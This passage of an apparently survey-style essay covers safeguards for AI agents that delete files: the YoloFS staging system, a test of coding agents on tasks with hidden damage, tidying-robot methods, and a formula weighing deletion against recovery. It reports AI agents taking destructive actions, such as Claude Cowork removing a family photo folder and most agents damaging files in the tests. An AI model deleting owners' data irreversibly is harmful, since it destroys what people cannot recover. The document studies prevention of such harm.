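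2. After each command, it saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. It can also reverse that return, since YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes.
3. It asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. The user's answer can become a rule for that file or folder, whichever command the agent uses.
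4. At the end, it shows the user the overall changes. The user can commit them, which applies them to the real files, or abort and discard them. The agent can do neither.

If Claude Cowork had been running on such a system, its command would have removed the photo folder only from the agent's view. The agent would have seen a list of deleted photos where it expected an empty folder. Even if it had continued, the photos would still have been on the disk when Davidov reviewed the changes.

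The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 11 tasks with hidden damage. In one, a command to check code for errors also deletes source files. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read in advance, and others were compiled programs that hid what they would do. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

| System | Result in the 11 tasks |
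|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8, left it for the user to reject in 3 |
| Claude Code alone | Caused damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot | Caused damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini | Caused damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | Asked to leave its sandbox, without showing the hidden effects |

The improvement is large and must come from YoloFS, because the first two rows use the same model. But the conditions were favorable, since the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, deliberately small enough for the agent to notice a missing file. A list of changes to a home directory could be thousands of lines long.

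In one of the three failures, a script copied source code to a new location and deleted the original folder. The agent noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of the task. In the other two, it accepted changes to settings files because they looked like the expected result. The damage it accepted looked like part of its task, while the damage it reversed had no obvious connection with the task. When an owner asks an agent to clear out old files, every deletion looks like part of the task, so an agent that wrongly considers a photo expendable would not recognize the mistake when it saw the photo on the list of deleted files.

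The owner would then have to find the mistake. In the three failures, the user could still have rejected the changes, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would have. Someone who has to review hundreds of deletions may approve them all, as many users already do with commands. The review would be more useful if it listed doubtful files first, which would require predicting what the owner wants to keep.

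Zhong and colleagues also measured how often YoloFS interrupts people during 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. YoloFS succeeded in 99% of them and needed 0.4 permissions per task on average, the same as Codex. Claude Code alone needed 0.9, Copilot 1.3 and Gemini 2.2. These figures count only interruptions that hold up the agent, which excludes the final review. Reviewing every task separately would add one decision per task, but a single review can cover a long session.

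Staging has other limits. YoloFS runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it could not have restored Yue's email. It also can't undo changes once the user commits them. Some of Khan and colleagues' participants changed their minds eight months after deciding to delete a file, and few people would leave an agent's changes uncommitted that long. Files the agent deletes also take up disk space until the user commits, so an owner who wants more space has a reason to commit quickly.

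An owner without a staged copy has to rely on backups or recovery tools. Of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% caused some permanent loss.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should repair damage it has caused. They collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans, and people tended to favor quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. A model trained on these preferences helped an agent choose between plans. In 50 recovery tasks, its repairs were rated 120 Elo points above those of the unaided agent, which means that people would prefer them about two times in three. But two people judging the same plans agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa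 of 0.15), so an agent that has just deleted somebody's photos should probably ask before trying to fix the problem.

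## What carries over from placing objects to deleting files

A robot that puts a mug in the wrong cupboard makes the owner look for it, but an agent that deletes the wrong photo may destroy it permanently. Researchers developed most methods of inferring an owner's wishes with tidying in mind. Only two of the systems below, Aletheia and KondoCloud, learned from people's decisions about managing their own files.

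| Case | Evidence | What it predicted | Who supplied the correct answer | Could the owner undo an error in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeep | A survey of 372 people | Where an object belongs | A majority of ten survey participants | Yes |
| TIDEE | Furnished virtual rooms | What is out of place and where it goes | The simulator's designers, and people comparing placements | Yes |
| TidyBot | A few placements by the owner | The receptacle for a new object | Owners whom the researchers invented | Yes, unless the object went in the trash |
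| APOLLO on PARSEC | Five arrangements by one person | The surface for an object | The same person's sixth arrangement | Yes |
| APOLLO on APOR | Five arrangements by a simulated user | The surface, or "leave unplaced" | An LLM playing the user | Yes |
| MessySurfaces | Photographs and close-ups | How to treat an object | The most popular answer among five strangers | Not if the robot threw the object away |
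| HAZARD | Values the agent received in advance | Which object to rescue next | The researchers | No |
| RLSP | The state of a room | What a person cares about | The researchers | Not if something broke |
| Ownership rules, by Tan and colleagues | Claims, objections and handling | Who owns an object and what the robot may do | Simulated owners | Not if the robot threw the object away |
| COOL | A log of who handled what | Who owns an object | The researchers | Yes |
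| Aletheia | Information about files and accounts | Keep, delete or protect | The files' owners | Not after permanent deletion |
| KondoCloud | One action by the owner, and similar files | Which files to treat alike | The files' owners | Not after permanent deletion |
| FileGram | Records of simulated users | A user's habits | The researchers' settings | It took no action |
| HippoCamp | Real files from several people | Facts and habits | Question writers, including some of the files' owners | It took no action |

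Owners had little to lose in any of these tests. Aletheia's study left people's accounts unchanged, KondoCloud's participants worked on a simulated copy, and most of the robots were simulated too. Nobody seems to have tried the robotics methods on deleting files, so any claim about how well they would work for that is an inference.

### Methods that carry over

An owner can read a written rule before a program acts on it. TidyBot's accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.5% when people, rather than the LLM, wrote the summaries, which suggests that owners could prevent many mistakes by correcting a bad rule. Wu and colleagues also found some evidence that people can tell whether placements fit a set of examples. When participants compared two methods' placements, they chose the ones closer to the benchmark's answers 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if "equal" verdicts count as agreement. Owners might do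 better with rules about their own files, since they know which exceptions they want, but no experiment has tested this.

TidyBot can also learn rules about how to handle objects. From four examples, its LLM generated the rule "Pick and place shirts, pick and toss socks." From similar examples, a file program could probably learn which files its owner archives and which they delete.

A rule for deletion would have to be more specific than most of TidyBot's. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) sets a useful standard. Its robot learns when to help by watching one person at a desk, and an LLM must describe each action's trigger fully enough that the action makes sense without other information. "Delete old installers" would fail because it doesn't specify how old they must be or what to do if the maker no longer offers the program. "Delete an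 installer if the same version is still on the maker's website" comes much closer to meeting the standard.

Looking closer before deciding should be easier with files than with objects. Kwon and colleagues' robot could see objects only from the outside, but an agent can open a file, compare it with other versions and search for messages that mention it. In the MessySurfaces experiments, 87% of raters on average considered the LLM's reasoning about what to find out appropriate, but its questions were mostly about an object's condition. Nobody has tested whether reading someone's files would reveal which ones that person is attached to.

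Wang and colleagues designed Thea to replace its camera images and distance measurements before every decision and then issue a single command, because the effects of physical actions are hard to predict. An agent that cleaned a drive this way would check and delete one folder at a time. That is slower than wiping thousands of files with one command, but it could have caught Claude Cowork's mistake with the family photos.

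APOLLO passes items it is uncertain about to an LLM. A program that deletes files should also hand off uncertain items, but to their owner. Huber and colleagues similarly suggest that COOL could ask a question, look for a name label or request confirmation when it is unclear who owns an object.

However, the owner might get far too many questions. APOLLO handed over 57% of the objects in APOR. At that rate, someone with 417 files, the median in the first KondoCloud study, would answer about 238 questions. A program could avoid most of these by keeping uncertain files and asking only about those that take up a lot of space or put the owner's privacy at risk.

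This depends on having an explicit option to leave things alone, as APOR and Aletheia do. A robot that can only choose between shelves will put everything on a shelf. But Collin and Ayub found that systems used this option less reliably as rooms became more complex. ContextSortLM's score for leaving the right objects alone fell from 0.25 in the simplest third of their environments to 0.16 in the most complex third, and APOLLO's fell from 0.51 to 0.38. A hard drive usually has many more folders than a room has surfaces, so a file program could have the same problem. A program would be safer if it left files alone by default and needed a good reason to delete one.

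### What changes when the action is deletion

Few examples of where people put things show what they throw away. In one example Wu and colleagues use to explain their prompts, two of the ten objects, both cans, go in a recycling bin. The robot in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* may put an object only next to the person, in a storage area or in the trash can. In RobotAgentBench, Mao and colleagues have robots follow written rules for disposing of things like paper waste and a snack wrapper.

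All three treat the bin as one more destination. This works for a snack wrapper, which almost anyone would throw away, but a program can't use this approach to learn why an owner would delete one photo and keep another. For that, it would need a record of the owner's past deletions, and most people's folders contain only the files they kept. KondoCloud collects this record by watching the owner delete files.

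Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a few valuable files. Suppose two programs each delete 300 files, including 3 that the owner wanted, so both have a precision of 99%. Each deletion gains the owner 1 point by freeing space and reducing clutter. The first program's three mistakes are installers, and deleting each one loses the owner 2 points, so the owner ends up 294 points ahead. The second program's three mistakes are family photos worth 600 points each, so the owner ends up 1,500 points behind.

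HAZARD avoids this problem by giving each object a value, but the researchers chose those values. Khan and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that each file was worth keeping, not how much they would lose without it. Valuable files are probably common, since 87% of participants reported keeping some files for sentimental reasons.

A file's survival is weaker evidence that someone wants it than a vase's survival in a busy room, unless people regularly clear out their files. But 16 of the 69 people in the first study by Brackenbury and colleagues said they didn't organize their Google Drive accounts at all, and another 28 did so only bit by bit while doing other things. Brackenbury and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were interested in older files they hadn't viewed recently, so neglect isn't good evidence that a file is unwanted, either.

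Files can also depend on each other in ways household objects seldom do. A video project may need forty clips from a folder its owner never opens. If a program showed the owner one of those clips without context, they might call it junk, even though deleting it would damage a project they want to keep. Even moving the clip could break the project's link to it, whereas a mug works in any cupboard.

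Aletheia could miss this because it evaluates each file separately, without information about links between files. Brackenbury and colleagues describe an earlier tool that tracks dependencies, such as the link between a script and the files it generated. A deletion program could use such a record to check what else depends on a file. It would also need the direction of the link, because someone can often recreate a script's output by running the script again but can't easily recreate the script from its output.

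Copies create a different problem. In Khan and colleagues' study, 91% of participants said their cloud accounts contained files that served as backups. A backup is expendable while the original exists, but if the original disappears, the backup may be the only copy left. People may also want several versions of a file because the versions differ. One participant, a hobbyist musician, kept earlier versions of songs in case a later one had a mistake.

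Finally, a program can't correct a wrong deletion by trying again. Wang and colleagues calculate how much retries help a robot. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the robot always recognizes a failure, then:

chance of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt has an 85% chance of success, allowing a second attempt raises the overall chance to about 98%. A robot can try again when a cup slips out of its gripper, but a software agent can't retry after permanently deleting the wrong file.

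Wang and colleagues also argue that software has an advantage over the physical world because every command returns a clear signal of success or failure. This signal is of limited use for deletion because it shows only whether the command ran, so a command that deletes the wrong folder still counts as a success.

### When deletion is worth the risk

A program can compare the benefit of deleting a file with the expected loss:

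delete only if b > p × L × (1 − r)

Here b is the benefit of deletion, such as more free space or less risk to the owner's privacy. The chance that the owner wants the file, now or later, is p. L is how much they would lose if it were gone for good, measured in the same units as b, and r is the chance that they could get it back. Rearranging the rule gives the highest acceptable value of p:

p < b ÷ (L × (1 − r))

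Suppose deleting a photo would bring a benefit of 1 point, and losing it forever would cost the owner 600. These numbers are invented, but they are plausible for a family photo that takes up very little space. If the owner can't recover the photo, the limit is:

1 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.17%

If there is a 95% chance of recovery, the limit is:

1 ÷ (600 × 0.05) ≈ 3.3%

Existing file programs are far less accurate than this. About 15% of the files that Aletheia would flag for deletion are ones the owner wants to keep or protect. That is almost 90 times the limit for files that can't be recovered and more than four times the limit for files that can. KondoCloud's participants kept 40% of the files it suggested deleting, although some of them may have overlooked a suggestion they would have accepted. Even the owners' decisions would not meet either limit, since eight months later they wanted about 14% of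 the files they had marked for deletion in Aletheia's study.

These comparisons are harsh, because most files that a program flags are worth much less than a family photo. With a benefit of 1 point and an error rate of 15%, deletion without recovery is worthwhile if the average loss from a mistake, L, is below about 7 points. With a 95% chance of recovery, that limit rises to about 135 points. Aletheia might therefore be accurate enough to delete old installers by itself, but nowhere near accurate enough to delete photos. This is an inference, because nobody has measured L for real files.

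The 15% is also an average over all the flagged files. The files that Aletheia is most confident about are presumably safer to delete, but showing that they are safe enough would take a lot of data. If a program makes no mistakes in n independent deletions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 0.17% would therefore take about 1,800 deletions without a mistake. Khan and colleagues collected decisions on 3,525 files, and Aletheia would flag only about 1,200 of a set that size. Showing that the rate is below 3.3% would take about 90 deletions without a mistake.

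Making files recoverable may therefore be easier than predicting well enough which ones their owners want. Raising r from 0 to 0.95 makes the limit twenty times as high, whatever the program's accuracy. Staging changes, as YoloFS does, keeps r close to 1 until the owner commits them.

Misplaced objects are much less of a problem. Suppose putting something away also earns 1 point, and having to look for it in the wrong cupboard loses 2. A robot should then move the object as long as the chance of a mistake is below 50%. TidyBot's error rate of 8.8% on its text benchmark is well below this limit, and APOLLO's error rate of about 39% on PARSEC is also below it. But 8.8% is more than 50 times the limit for a photo that the owner can't recover.

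### Measuring whether a file can be replaced

A program can estimate r without knowing what a file means to its owner. Saric, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web*, examined whether people could free up space by deleting files that they could download again. When someone downloads a file, Windows often stores its web address in hidden metadata. The researchers collected this information for up to 25 of the largest files on each of nine people's computers, 180 files in total. They checked the addresses 95 days later. The recorded download links gave these results:

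| Could the owner download the file again? | Files |
|---|---|
| Yes, and so could anyone else | 11 |
| Presumably, for example by logging in | 27 |
| No | 138 |
| Unclear | 4 |

The researchers could confirm that files were available in only 6% of cases. The share rises to 21% if all 27 presumed cases are correct, but that is probably too optimistic. Five of those 27 files had a recorded address on a computer's own drive instead of the web. Many of the other failures occurred because the metadata didn't contain a useful address. Ninety-three files had no download link, and another 40 had a link to the website of a video or PDF converter.

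Saric and colleagues estimate that their method could save an average of 989 MB per person, but most of this is also uncertain. Only about 171 MB comes from files that anyone could download. The other 818 MB comes from files the researchers presumed were available through a second recorded address, usually the page that had linked to the file. These include five files from the same computer. Three of the five were between 1 and 2 GB each, so together they probably account for 40% to 80% of the 818 MB.

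The researchers propose a safer procedure for real use. A program would download a fresh copy of the file and compare its cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, with that of the local file. If the hashes matched and the owner agreed, the program would replace the file with a small "recipe" containing its web address, hash and original location. The researchers could not test this step because they did not collect hashes of the participants' files.

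The program would also check regularly that the online copy still existed, but if the copy disappeared after the program had deleted the local file, the warning would come too late. Four of the files in the study, for example, came from a storage service that had shut down by the time the researchers checked. A file available from several independent sources would be safer to delete.

Saric and colleagues did not ask people what their files meant to them, and for this purpose they didn't need to. Someone who loves a downloaded film loses little by deleting it if they can get an identical copy whenever they want. This is less true of physical things, as some of the people Kirk and Sellen interviewed felt that nothing could replace an original. In Saric and colleagues' study, six of one participant's largest files had "Zoom meeting" in their names. Recordings like these may exist nowhere else,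 but one could be a dull meeting and another the last call with a grandparent. A program can check whether another copy exists, but it needs other evidence to judge how much the owner would miss the recording.

Asking owners whether they have another copy may not give a reliable estimate of r. *Evaluating Personal Archiving Strategies for Internet-based Information* (2007) describes interviews in which people treated each copy of their files as a backup for the other. One man wasn't worried about losing his photos on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, because he had the originals on his PC. Soon afterward, he said that if a catastrophe happened, he could presumably get his photos back from Flickr. The researchers noticed some of this circular reasoning in every interview. The online copies were also often incomplete or lower in resolution, so they could not fully replace the originals.

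Software could make the same mistake. If one agent cleans up a laptop while another cleans up the owner's cloud storage, each could delete its copy of a photo because the other copy still exists. To prevent this, an agent would have to confirm that the other copy is complete and that nothing else is about to delete it.

The owner also has to discover the loss while the copy still exists. Suppose a trash folder keeps every deleted file for 30 days, but owners realize within that time that they want only half of the files they will eventually want back. Then r is 0.5, even though the trash folder works perfectly, and the limit for the family photo is 0.33% instead of 3.3%.
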